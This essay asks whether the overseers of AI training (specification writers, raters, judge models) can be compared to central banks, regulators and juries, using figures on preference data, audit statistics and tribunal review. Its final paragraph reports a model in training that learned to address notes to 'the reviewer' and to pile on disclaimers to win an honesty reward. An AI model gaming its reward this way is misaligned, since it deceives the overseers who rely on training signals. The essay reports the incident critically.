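# Scale, speed and irreversibility as limits on comparing AI training oversight to delegated expert bodies

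## The comparison between expert public bodies and the overseers of AI training

Democracies leave a good deal of power in the hands of people nobody elected. A central bank committee sets interest rates, a regulator writes rules with the force of law, and a jury decides whether a defendant goes to prison. Each of these is a delegated expert body: a group of unelected people who hold a bounded public power under law. (Jurors are experts only in a stretched sense, since what they bring is ordinary judgment about facts, but the puzzle about their authority is much the same.)

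AI systems also depend on the judgment of unelected people. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to continue text and then learns how it should behave. In the second stage, some people write the principles it should follow, some judge its answers, and some build or choose other models to do the judging. These people, its overseers, hold no public office, but their decisions shape the answers it will give to a patient or a voter.

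Expert public bodies such as central banks and courts are an appealing model for the overseers of AI training because they have long dealt with the problem of unelected power. But training judgments are made quickly and in enormous numbers, can't be easily separated out once the model has absorbed them, and are seldom reconsidered. Whether these differences undermine the comparison depends on what made delegation to the older bodies acceptable.

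### What makes delegation acceptable

Voters cannot remove a central banker as they can a government that fails them. Paul Tucker (2018), a former central banker, warns in *Unelected Power* that this slowly erodes trust in government unless delegation follows principles that the public understands. He is concerned with independent agencies, which control their own policy instruments, whose members have secure jobs, and whose budgets do not depend on politicians' goodwill each year.

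In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, a short summary of his book, Tucker bases the case for expert public bodies on credible commitment. He rejects the usual argument that experts know more, because a government could ask experts to publish their advice and then make the decision itself. A politician who promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise before an election, and everyone knows it, so the promise does little good. An official whose reputation depends on delivering low inflation can make the promise credible. But commitment problems occur in every part of government, so this argument alone would justify delegating nearly everything.

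Hence a longer list, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. A legislature should insulate an agency from politics only after wide public debate, and only if:

- it can specify the goal;
- society's preferences about that goal are reasonably stable;
- there is a real problem of commitment;
- the tools should work, and outside experts exist who can judge the results;
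- the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or values;
- the legislature is able to oversee it;
- society can bestow the kind of esteem that binds officials to their task.

Tucker then adds design precepts, including an objective that outsiders can monitor, a committee whose members each have one vote, published principles for using discretion, and a plan for emergencies.

The political theorist Jens van 't Klooster argues in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* that central bankers routinely choose ends, not just the means to ends set by politicians. When the pound fell after the Brexit vote, the Bank of England expected inflation to overshoot its target. It accepted the inflation rather than raise interest rates, arguing that a rise would have increased unemployment by 250,000. A mandate to keep prices stable does not settle that choice. Some mandates settle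 very little. The European treaties direct the European Central Bank to support the Union's general objectives, which in theory include peace and the sustainable development of the Earth.

One might conclude that central banks are illegitimate. The economist Paul Samuelson came close to that in 1964, when he told the US Congress that a truly independent central bank had no place in American life. Van ’t Klooster thinks this goes too far. There are only so many elected officials, and they lack the time and knowledge to decide everything. The consideration he finds decisive is a democratic one: a flat ban on delegating political choices would take away from voters the choice of whether to delegate. So a government may hand over even political decisions, provided it can justify doing so. It has to show that better decisions make up for its own loss of control, and voters who disagree can elect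 somebody else. (He also thinks that today's central banks no longer pass this test, because the standard justifications date from before the 2008 crisis, when the banks had one main tool and one main goal.)

Tucker and van ’t Klooster disagree about how much discretion experts may have. They agree that elected people must decide whether the arrangement continues. Five conditions come out of the two accounts, though neither author puts them in this form:

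1. A bounded mandate. Someone other than the expert sets the purpose and the outer limits of the power. Van ’t Klooster's argument allows for vagueness inside those limits.
2. Attributable decisions. Outsiders can tell who decided what. Tucker's voting committee serves this end, because open disagreement shows where each member stands.
3. Stated reasons. In an article for the Cato Institute, Tucker explains that reasons make challenge possible and push officials towards consistency.
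4. A delegator who can take the power back. The legislature that created the agency can amend its mandate or abolish it.
5. Review. Somebody outside the body can examine its decisions and, in some cases, overturn them.

This list omits credible commitment because it is a reason for delegating and does not constrain the expert afterwards. It also omits Tucker's ban on big distributional choices, because central banks would fail it. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, applies Tucker's criteria to interest rates and finds that central banks do make such choices, sacrificing jobs and wages to keep prices stable. Van ’t Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, cites an estimate that the Bank of England's asset purchases added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households and an average of £350,000 to that of the richest tenth. A standard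 that the leading example of legitimate delegation cannot meet is a poor way to judge anyone else, though omitting it makes this test easier for AI overseers to pass than Tucker's.

### Three public bodies against the five conditions

| Condition | Central bank committee | Rule-making regulator | US criminal jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded mandate | Loosely | Loosely | Yes: one case, fixed charges |
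| Attributable decisions | Yes: a known committee votes | Yes: the agency issues the rule | Yes, to the jury as a group |
| Stated reasons | Yes | Yes, and courts check them | No |
| Delegator can take power back | Yes, by changing the law | Yes, by changing the law | The power lapses with the verdict |
| Review | Of its legal limits, rarely of the decision | Yes, in court | Of convictions, not acquittals |

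Every body in the comparison has some weakness. Central banks do worst on review. Money and Banking notes that nobody else in government can reverse a central bank's decisions as long as the bank stays within its remit. Courts may ask whether it has exceeded its mandate, as German and European judges did over the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds, but a firm that fails after a rate rise has nowhere to take its complaint. In his earlier article, van ’t Klooster also complains that the reasons central banks give tend to show why a policy is legal but not why the bank chose it.

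Australia is an exception. Its treasurer can override the central bank. According to Morris, the two sides must first try to agree. If they fail, the bank submits a statement of its view, the cabinet in effect settles the policy, and the government formally accepts responsibility and lays both sides' statements before Parliament. No treasurer has ever completed this procedure. Paul Keating once threatened to use it to get interest rates raised, and by his own account the threat worked.

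Regulators are strong on procedure, where central banks are weak. Nicholas Caputo (2025) summarises the American arrangements in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. An agency must announce a proposed rule and take comments from the people it affects. It must then give its true reasons, and a court can check that it did so and that it considered the whole record, even when the judges cannot tell whether the rule is a good one. However, a regulator's mandate can be vague. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to act in "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", which rules out very little. American courts require only that a statute contain an "intelligible principle", a phrase that Tucker, in the Cato Institute article, considers to have become empty. Some regulators also cannot explain their decisions. Bank supervisors insist that they must not publish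 the condition of a bank they supervise, so nobody can hold them to account until it has failed, an arrangement Tucker calls a "trust us" regime.

Juries give no reasons for their verdicts. An American criminal jury answers only "guilty" or "not guilty". The prosecution cannot appeal a "not guilty" verdict, however perverse, because the Constitution bans trying a person twice for the same offence.

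Juries don't explain their verdicts, yet hardly anyone concludes that they are illegitimate. This suggests that the conditions for legitimacy can partly substitute for one another. A jury decides a single case, after a public trial under a judge, and then disbands. A central bank committee keeps its power for years, so it has more need to explain itself. Tucker's scheme for the courts likewise responds to a gap in one place with more scrutiny in another. Where an agency's regime satisfies his principles and no basic rights are at stake, he would have judges ask only whether a decision was unreasonable. Where the regime falls short and basic rights are at stake, he would let them review the merits. So the fact that AI overseers miss a condition doesn't settle much until we know whether anything makes up for it.

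### Who decides what in training

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes the basic training method in three steps. A company trains a model on a large amount of text until it can predict what comes next. It then collects judgments on pairs of the model's answers and uses them to build a second model that can score any answer. Finally, it adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher scores. Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024 and warns that outsiders have trouble determining any company's exact method, but these steps are enough to show where decisions are made.

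Suppose a user writes that the ibuprofen she took two hours ago hasn't helped her back, and asks whether she can take more now.

The developer's staff influenced the answer to her question about ibuprofen long before she asked it, by writing the model's specification. A specification, which some developers call a constitution, is the document of rules and principles that a developer wants its model to follow. For an early version of its own, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Suppose the specification in her case includes the principles of being helpful and avoiding harm, but doesn't mention ibuprofen. The two principles conflict on her question.

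During training, the model produces two answers to a prompt like hers. Answer A gives the usual gap between doses and the daily limit, asks about ulcers, kidney trouble and blood thinners, and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. Answer B declines to give medical advice and suggests a pharmacist. A rater, someone the developer pays to judge outputs, prefers A. This judgment on a single output or pair of outputs is called a verdict. A second rater with the same instructions might well prefer B, and neither would be disobeying. They have what is called alignment discretion, the latitude available to whoever issues verdicts when the principles conflict or give no answer.

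Each choice a rater makes is small, but raters' habits have a cumulative effect. Caputo reports that when raters rewarded caution, the resulting models avoided any question near a touchy subject, and he quotes critics who speak of "the tyranny of the crowdworker".

Developers then train a reward model on the verdicts to score any output, fitting it so that the answers raters preferred tend to score higher. If most raters sided with the first one, the model will tend to score frank, careful medical answers somewhat above refusals, but it will not contain a ruling on ibuprofen.

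A judge model can take over the human rater's role. This is the main change in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a language model uses a written principle to compare two responses and choose between them. People still write the principle and choose the judge model, but fewer people exercise discretion, and they do so at an earlier stage.

The model in training comes last. When the scores for its answers come back, the training process changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This compresses many verdicts into the weights, where no single verdict remains as a separate decision that anyone could read. Months later, another user asks about paracetamol for a feverish toddler. The authors, both raters and the judge model all influenced the answer, but none of them decided it.

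Central banking has a similar chain. In his later chapter, van 't Klooster traces a mandate down through the bank. The legislature writes it, the bank turns it into measurable objectives and a strategy, a committee sets the interest rate, and trading staff choose which assets to buy. People also use discretion at every level of this chain, but each level has somebody in charge, and a legislature is at the top. AI training differs because a company is at the top and no person writes the answer that the model finally gives.

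### What Caputo borrows from law

Caputo has gone to the law for help with AI twice, and the two papers cast the AI system in different roles. In the 2025 paper it plays the government agency. His question is when people should let AI systems do the work of governing AI, such as proposing the level of risk at which a company must run a full safety evaluation. He takes five lessons from administrative law, the body of law that controls agencies:

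- It is possible to give an expert real power and still keep it to its purpose.
- Delegation should be specific and limited, and some matters may be unfit for it.
- Rules of procedure can partly make up for an overseer's ignorance of the subject.
- Public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate.
- Relying on someone else's competence is not always a mistake.

Even so, he would probably leave the final say on a risk threshold to an accountable human.

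Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares an AI model to a judge, its training data to precedent, and a new prompt to a new case. When past cases support several answers, a judge has to rely on something else. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed general principles of political morality, which Caputo likens to a constitution for an AI model. Cass Sunstein proposed analogy from one case to the next, which Caputo likens to training on cases that experts have evaluated.

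Neither paper treats the human overseers as the experts, as the comparison requires. The lesson about procedure applies best to AI training. A developer could require each rater to note which principle decided a verdict, and someone with no medical training could check whether the notes made sense. But a court reviewing an agency can examine a decision and a record, and it is much less clear what a reviewer of a trained model would examine.

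Caputo calls the 2025 analysis preliminary and says that in many areas administrative law does not fit the problems of AI governance. The law is also changing, and in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. In the essay on jurisprudence, he concedes that when one model oversees another, people see less of what is going on and have two models to align instead of one. He leaves open whether the law's answers are the best available. His lessons support borrowing only an agency's procedures, which is a much more modest step than borrowing its authority.

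### The argument against the comparison

The case that scale, speed and irreversibility defeat the comparison goes like this:

1. Delegating power to unelected experts is legitimate when they work under the five conditions.
2. The overseers of AI training do not work under them. Their verdicts are too many and too quick for anyone to review, compression destroys the separate decisions, and the people affected cannot appeal, that is, have a particular decision reconsidered by someone else.
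3. So the comparison with expert public bodies cannot justify the overseers' power.
4. So society needs new institutions to oversee training.

There is a gap between the second line and the third. If the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, overseers could fail them and still have some other claim to legitimacy. If they are necessary, juries and central banks are illegitimate too, which leaves no legitimate body to compare AI companies with. The version worth testing is an intermediate one, in which overseers fall short of the conditions by more than the public bodies do and nothing compensates for the shortfall.

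The second premise contains four claims, any one of which could be false while the others hold. Scale is mostly a threat to review, speed to the giving of reasons, and compression to attribution. Lack of appeal is a defect that some public bodies share. The argument's fourth line also needs more support, since showing that a comparison fails does not show that old institutions can no longer adapt. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri has proposed a publicly written constitution for AI, which may be a good idea, but the argument as it stands does not show that.

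### The missing delegator

A critic could reject the comparison outright, because Tucker's principles govern public power that a legislature hands to an agency, and no legislature handed anything to the people who train Claude or ChatGPT. A company decides how its product should answer questions about painkillers, much as a publisher decides what goes into a home medical guide, and it is accountable to its customers, its owners and the ordinary law. On this view, the five conditions apply to raters no more than they apply to copy editors. Van 't Klooster lends this view some support. He traces the legitimacy of central banks to the governments that delegated to them, and he observes that the permissibility of independence only becomes an issue where there is public authority over money.

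Van ’t Klooster points out that the democratic worries about central bankers also apply to private bankers. Commercial banks create most of the money in circulation by making loans, so they decide who gets to buy a house or start a business, though voters did not choose them either. A wholly private monetary system would leave the public with little to decide, but he argues that this would not make it more democratic. Power over people's lives needs a justification whether or not a statute conferred it. The same argument can be made about AI. Caputo describes models as taking on a growing range of decision-making roles in society, and a tendency that training puts into a widely used model reaches everyone who asks it a similar question. A publisher's medical guide, by contrast, can be compared with its rivals, and every reader who wants to check it finds the same text.

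The strength of the reply depends on how far that reach extends and how easily people can get answers elsewhere. The reply does show that "this is only a product" does not settle the question. The lack of a public delegator would also somewhat weaken the argument against the comparison, because training oversight would then fail the fourth condition for a reason unrelated to scale, speed or compression. It would fail even with only ten verdicts a year, each signed, explained and open to appeal. The company's managers are delegators of a kind, since they can dismiss raters and rewrite the specification, but the public did not choose them. Legislatures handled the equivalent problem in banking mostly by licensing and supervising private firms, and only partly by creating a public body to do the work itself. An AI developer may therefore most closely resemble a commercial bank, and a public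 overseer of training would correspond to the central bank.

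## The number of judgments and the limits of case-by-case review

Somebody has to answer for each decision a public body makes, and one person can answer for only a limited number. The relevant measure of scale is therefore the number of verdicts per accountable decision-maker, meaning someone outsiders can identify and hold responsible. A nine-member committee that makes eight interest-rate decisions a year makes slightly less than one per member. If a company trains a model on a million verdicts and twenty managers answer for them, each answers for 50,000.

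Raters also make decisions, and counting them among the people accountable for the model would greatly lower the ratio of judgments to people. But many raters are contractors whom nobody outside the company could name, and if the model turns out badly, the public will blame the company. The ratio therefore includes raters' verdicts but leaves raters out of the number of accountable people.

### How many verdicts there are

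*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on the model of that name, lists 1,418,091 comparisons in which human raters chose the better of two answers. This is one of the few exact counts for a major model. The raters wrote the prompts, and Meta collected their judgments in weekly batches. Meta also used another 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets. More than a million of those came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users vote for the answers they like. Most of those voters presumably did not know they were helping to train an AI model.

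Counts for later models are much harder to find. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to August 2025. The early projects used between 50,000 and 200,000 pairs. He found no count for GPT-4 or its successors, for any Claude model after the first, or for Google's Gemini and Gemma. His summary puts Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in the millions, but his entry for Qwen gives no figure. Meta's report on Llama 3 mentions "larger datasets" without a number and says that models generated most of the training data. The documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 don't explain whether or how the developers used human verdicts.

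Smaller research projects disclose more. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports 195,123 preference examples and about three million example answers for the model to imitate. The project's own annotated preference set covers only 2,243 prompts, typically with one accepted answer and two or three rejected ones. That comes to about 5,200 rejected answers, so most of the preference examples presumably came from elsewhere.

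Judge models can produce verdicts in bulk without human raters. *TaP* (2025) describes a Chinese-language dataset of 261,874 items on 27,715 prompts, in which at least five language models judged each pair of answers. If each item is one pair, the models gave at least 1.3 million verdicts, nearly as many as Meta's human raters gave for Llama 2.

All these figures depend on what one counts. Chalkidis recounts that about forty contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time for an early OpenAI model. A contractor who ranked nine answers to a single prompt could produce 36 pairwise comparisons. The human counts also leave out the scores that a reward model later assigns in place of a rater. Meta, for example, had its model write several answers to each prompt, scored them all with the reward model, and trained on the best one, but the published total includes none of those scores.

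### What a reviewer could check

Spending two minutes re-reviewing each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 47,000 hours, or 22 years of forty-hour weeks for one reviewer without a holiday. Two minutes is far too little for longer outputs. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) call for 10 to 15 minutes to compare two research reports, and the project flags any pair that a rater finishes in under three. At twelve and a half minutes each, the 1.4 million comparisons would take one reviewer about 140 years.

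Meta could afford to hire 23 people to do the 23 years' work in one year, but each would then issue more than 60,000 verdicts that nobody had reviewed. At this scale, case-by-case review just adds a second layer of raters. Meta seems to have reserved it for a much smaller job. Its managers reviewed the 27,540 example answers that people had written for the model to imitate, and approved each one that Meta used. Chalkidis reads that check as covering only the examples, not the comparisons.

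A statistical audit is much cheaper. The auditor draws verdicts at random, checks them, and infers the error rate of the whole set. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample of

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Estimating an error rate of 10% to within one percentage point requires checking about 3,460 verdicts. That sample works as well for a billion verdicts as for a million, because the total barely matters when it is much larger than the sample. One person spending two minutes on each verdict could finish in three weeks.

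Random checks can easily miss rare errors. Suppose one verdict in 100,000 is gravely wrong, such as a rater preferring an answer that gives a toddler an adult's dose. The chance that *n* random checks all miss such verdicts is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, so an auditor would need about 300,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A set the size of Meta's would contain about fourteen, and the auditor would have to read the whole set to be sure of finding them all.

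| Task | Checks | Hours at 2 minutes each | Hours at 12.5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck every *Llama 2* comparison | 1,418,091 | 47,000 | 295,000 |
| Estimate a 10% error rate to within one point | 3,460 | 115 | 720 |
| Detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 9% | 27,000 | 900 | 5,600 |
| Find one example of a 1-in-100,000 error | 300,000 | 10,000 | 62,500 |

An auditor can improve on random search by looking where serious errors are likely, for instance by pulling out every prompt that mentions a child and a medicine. But this works only for dangers someone has already thought of.

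As the third row of the table shows, a developer who rewrites the raters' guidelines needs about 13,500 checks before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a similar problem in comparisons between models. Most of the differences in large preference datasets were small, and detecting them would take far more judgments than researchers usually collect. Optimizing how the judgments were divided among kinds of prompt helped little, because in most cases every kind was about equally informative. Lee concludes that when a human evaluation finds no difference between two models, the reason is often too few judgments. A developer that audits small samples could likewise wrongly conclude that its new guidelines changed nothing or did no harm.

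All of this assumes that the auditor can recognize an error. But raters can disagree without breaking any rule, as in the ibuprofen example, and such cases are common. Meta's raters recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. Meta's safety reward model matched their choice on 94% of the safety pairs where they found one answer significantly better, but on only 55% of those where they found it negligibly better or weren't sure, which is close to chance. *Llama 2* attributes the drop partly to the raters' subjectivity, and notes that human raters also agree with one another less on close pairs. An auditor who overrules a rater on such a pair may have found only a difference of opinion. So before sampling starts, somebody has to decide what counts as an error, and public tribunals have had a lot of trouble deciding this.

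### Tribunals with too many cases

Public bodies were deciding cases in very large numbers long before language models existed. Lawyers call this mass adjudication, and disability and veterans' benefits are the standard examples. American federal agencies now decide more cases than all the regular federal courts combined, according to *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues. Ordinary courts also have large caseloads. *The New Due Process*, by Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, cites an estimate of 13.7 million civil cases in American state courts in 2022, many over debts, evictions and child support.

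Some of these courts now look a little like an AI company's training operation, in that a few people write instructions and many others apply them. After the housing crash, foreclosure filings in one Miami court rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000, or roughly 5,000 for each of its two dozen judges. The presiding judge, Jennifer Bailey, decided that the court could not "judge our way out". *Managerial Courts*, by Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, describes how she hired case managers to screen the files and flag problems on a cover sheet. The court also issued a 53-page book of standard instructions and checklists, and sent some cases to mediation without a judge.

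Critics had feared something like this for decades. In 1982 the Supreme Court justice Lewis Powell warned of "wholesale justice", and the legal scholar Owen Fiss soon wrote of "Rule by Nobody". Engstrom and colleagues are more sympathetic. In most American civil cases one side now has a lawyer and the other doesn't, and they think that a well-managed court will often be more accurate than one that leaves the two sides to fight it out, although some of the new methods may be unconstitutional. Marcus and colleagues add that a right to present evidence is worth little to a tenant who doesn't know how to use it. Fairness in their view also requires courts to monitor the whole system and reduce its errors, an idea they trace to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote in 1974 of "the management side of due process". (Evelyn Douek has made a similar case about social media companies' decisions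 to remove posts.)

If they are right, being unable to review every verdict weakens the comparison less than it first seems to. A developer could sample its decisions, look for patterns and fix the causes, as a good tribunal does. Whether good tribunals manage this is an empirical question, and one piece of evidence on it is unusually strong.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from American veterans who dispute the government's decisions on their benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a specialised court. The Board had about 90 judges, who decided some 50,000 cases a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). That is more than 550 per judge, or over two every working day. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme, in which a team of full-time staff attorneys checked a small, randomly selected share of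 the judges' draft opinions for legal errors. When they found one, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

The lottery made the programme a natural experiment, since reviewed and unreviewed cases should otherwise have been alike. If the review was removing errors, veterans should have appealed less often in the reviewed cases and the court should have returned fewer of them. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, tested this on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the Board reviewed between 5% and 10% of drafts. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or on remands, in which the court sends a case back for more work, and the sample was too large for its size to explain the result. The abstract of the working-paper version reports the same null result for reversals.

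The Board's incentives explain this. The programme was meant both to correct errors and to produce an accuracy rate, and Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that producing the rate got in the way of correcting errors. The Board reported its accuracy to Congress, and its performance figures affected its funding. Stanford News reports that the reviewers counted errors in an extremely deferential way, which let the Board claim for more than a decade that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had found free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. David Ames, who co-wrote the study and had run the review office, said that some of the Board's best attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

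The three-quarters figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans with a strong case are more likely to appeal and a remand is not a finding that the veteran should have won. Elizabeth Curda of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in her testimony *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that about three-quarters of the reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations. She also reports that Board officials thought the standard for an adequate explanation was too subjective, and that they pointed out that many remands come out of mediation without a judge examining the case. These are fair points against the accuracy figures, but they don't show that the review programme worked. If reviewers had caught the weak explanations in the drafts they read, fewer of those cases would have come back.

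By the time Curda testified, the Board was deciding about 100,000 cases a year and still checking only a sample, about 300 drafts a month. That was enough to estimate its yearly accuracy rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. In the 2022 fiscal year its reviewers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under the newer of its two appeals procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The sampling was sound, but the reviewers looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". Over the four years to 2022 the court sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. A single official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years, and it didn't track whether judges corrected the errors reviewers pointed out.

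An AI developer that audited its own raters would face the same temptation. It would decide what counted as an error, and a narrow definition would give it a better number to publish. If its auditors flagged only indisputable mistakes, they would pass both answers to the ibuprofen question and every other verdict that depended on discretion, which is where oversight matters most. Researchers could at least compare the Board's accuracy rate with the rulings of the court above it. An audit of raters would need a substitute for that court, such as outside reviewers who choose their own definition of error. Ames and colleagues similarly conclude that tribunals need outside pressure and oversight by the people affected, as well as better internal management.

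Developers can check whether judgments are consistent more easily than the Board can. Curda's office recommended that the Board study whether its judges were deciding consistently, and the Board disagreed. Inconsistency is hard to prove there because no two veterans have quite the same medical history. A developer can give the same pair of answers to two raters, or to the same judge model twice, and count how often the verdicts differ.

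Mass adjudication therefore shows that scale is not new, and that a public body can keep its legitimacy even when nobody can recheck all its work. But it supports AI companies less than one might expect, because the Board's quality control failed even though a judge signs each decision and a court can find the explanation inadequate. A rater's verdict usually has no signature or explanation. Raters could explain their verdicts, as the project on research reports requires them to write down the main reason for each choice, which it uses only for auditing and quality control.

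### The people who write the specification

Defenders of the comparison can reply that these are the wrong decisions to count. Nobody assesses a central bank by reviewing every bond its traders buy. On this view, the small group that writes the specification and configures the judge models is the counterpart of the bank's interest-rate committee. That group might make a few dozen important choices for each model, and the company could publish all of them with reasons, so scale would hardly be a problem.

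This reply is strong, because one policy choice can outweigh thousands of individual verdicts. When Meta's raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, Meta left the pair out of the training data because it believed that people would prefer safer answers anyway. That rule overrode the judgment of every rater who had disagreed. In its early project with forty contractors, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, and then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The switch must have changed a great many verdicts, yet OpenAI could disclose it in one sentence. The move to judge models also strengthens the reply, since a written instruction to a judge model can replace the habits of a whole workforce.

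But companies often don't publish decisions that they could. For half of the six model families, Chalkidis found no statement of who had chosen the objectives. In the others, it was most likely the development team, acting for the company. OpenAI's early paper openly described the objectives as the preferences of the researchers who designed the study and, by proxy, of OpenAI. Chalkidis found that later documents mostly left out such statements, and that information about training data became scarce too. Anthropic has published Claude's constitution, so a specification can be made public. But a central bank's critics can also see the names and votes of its committee members. To match that, a developer would have to say who approved the specification and the instructions to its judge models, and which verdicts it discarded.

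A harder problem for the reply is how much the people at the top leave undecided. A trader's choice between two government bonds has little effect on the interest rate the committee set, but raters who keep ranking frank medical answers above refusals are together deciding what "helpful" means when someone is in pain. Chalkidis found that developers rarely explain how to rank their objectives when they conflict, and that raters have considerable discretion, although training and screening push them towards the developer's views. For its first published preference data, Anthropic mostly let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". The more recent guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* deliberately set no fixed weights for the different qualities of a report, because the aim was to learn how people trade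 them off.

Replacing the raters with judge models moves this discretion to the models but doesn't remove it. *TaP* used at least five judges rather than one. If written criteria settled every case, one competent judge would have been enough. A company can publish the name of its judge model and the exact instructions it gave, and outsiders will still not know how the model decides cases the instructions don't settle.

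The specification's authors could find out how much they are leaving to others by judging a random sample of pairs themselves, without seeing the original verdicts. OpenAI did something similar when it selected contractors partly by how well their rankings agreed with its researchers'. Judging 3,460 short pairs would take the authors about 115 hours in total and would measure how often they disagree with the raters or judge models to within two percentage points, whatever the rate. If they disagreed on 3% of pairs, the authors would be deciding nearly everything, and scale would not undermine the comparison with a central bank committee. A rate of 30%, in a set the size of Meta's, would mean that the authors would have decided some 425,000 verdicts differently. Some of that would be noise, because the authors would also disagree with one another, so they would need to have two of them judge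 part of the sample and subtract their own disagreements before attributing the rest to the raters or judge models.

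## The speed of judgment and the speed of training

Speed in AI training can mean the time an overseer spends on a single verdict, or the time between that verdict and its effect on the model. An overseer who decides in seconds may decide badly or be unable to give a reason. If the model changes within minutes of a verdict, nobody has time to catch a mistake before it takes effect. A developer could fix either of these problems without fixing the other.

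### How long a verdict takes

How long a judgment takes depends mostly on how much there is to read. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), raters gave 2,100 verdicts on each of two datasets, taking a median of 47 seconds on the one about helpfulness and 48 on the one about harmlessness. Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) had harder questions and long answers, and took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two answers. Annotators in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) took a median of only 4.1 seconds to decide whether an educational conversation met a single criterion. Three people made each of those decisions, and all three agreed 90% of the time, so very quick verdicts aren't necessarily careless.

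Researchers would have to give raters the same pairs under different time limits to find out whether more time improves verdicts. None of these projects was designed to do that, but *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes fairly close. Its raters either compared two answers of different quality or scored answers against written criteria. Comparing took a median of 1.92 minutes and scoring took 4.73, yet the raters who compared were better at identifying good answers. But the two methods differ in more than time, and the raters who compared answers chose the better one only about 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

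Seven people compared 60 pairs of short stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The slowest took a median of 418 seconds per pair, and the fastest, a professional reader, took 108. Reading a pair in 108 seconds requires a speed of about 500 words a minute, even if no time is spent rating the stories on six dimensions. The researchers repeated the analysis without each person's verdicts in turn and found that the fast reader had not skewed the results. This suggests that the fast reader broadly agreed with the others, though all seven could have made the same mistakes.

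Extra time may not help much if a rater has no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often make up a preference on the spot, especially about values. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority view of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who spent ten more minutes on the ibuprofen question still might not know how much risk an adult should be free to take. Raters also usually work alone, so a longer time limit would not let them argue through their uncertainty with one another, as jurors can.

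Speed is a more direct threat to the giving of reasons, one of the five conditions for legitimate delegation. The raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* also explained their verdicts aloud afterwards, which took roughly five times as long as the verdicts themselves. But when the raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* marked the particular passages they reacted to, each pair took only 9% longer, presumably because they had already had to read closely. For a set the size of Meta's, spoken reasons would add about 110,000 hours of work and marked passages about 14,000. At an assumed $30 an hour, that comes to $3.3 million or $425,000, which a large developer can afford. So if raters give no reasons, the developer has chosen not to pay for them. (Whether the reasons would be the real ones is another matter, if Ghafouri and colleagues are right.)

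### From a verdict to its effect

The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year. US agencies commonly give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, and must usually publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. Both timetables give people a chance to object or change their minds.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, has no such gaps. As soon as a reward model or judge model scores one batch of answers, a program adjusts the weights, and the changed model writes the next batch. A round can take minutes, and a training run can include thousands of rounds.

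Nobody reads the scores before the weights change, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Suppose each round produces 4,000 scored answers. At 47 seconds each, one person would need 52 hours to check a single round. The obstacle is again the number of scores, since even a very slow training run would need a great many readers.

People therefore notice bad habits only after the model has learned them. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic saw that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training to return to a version without these habits, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

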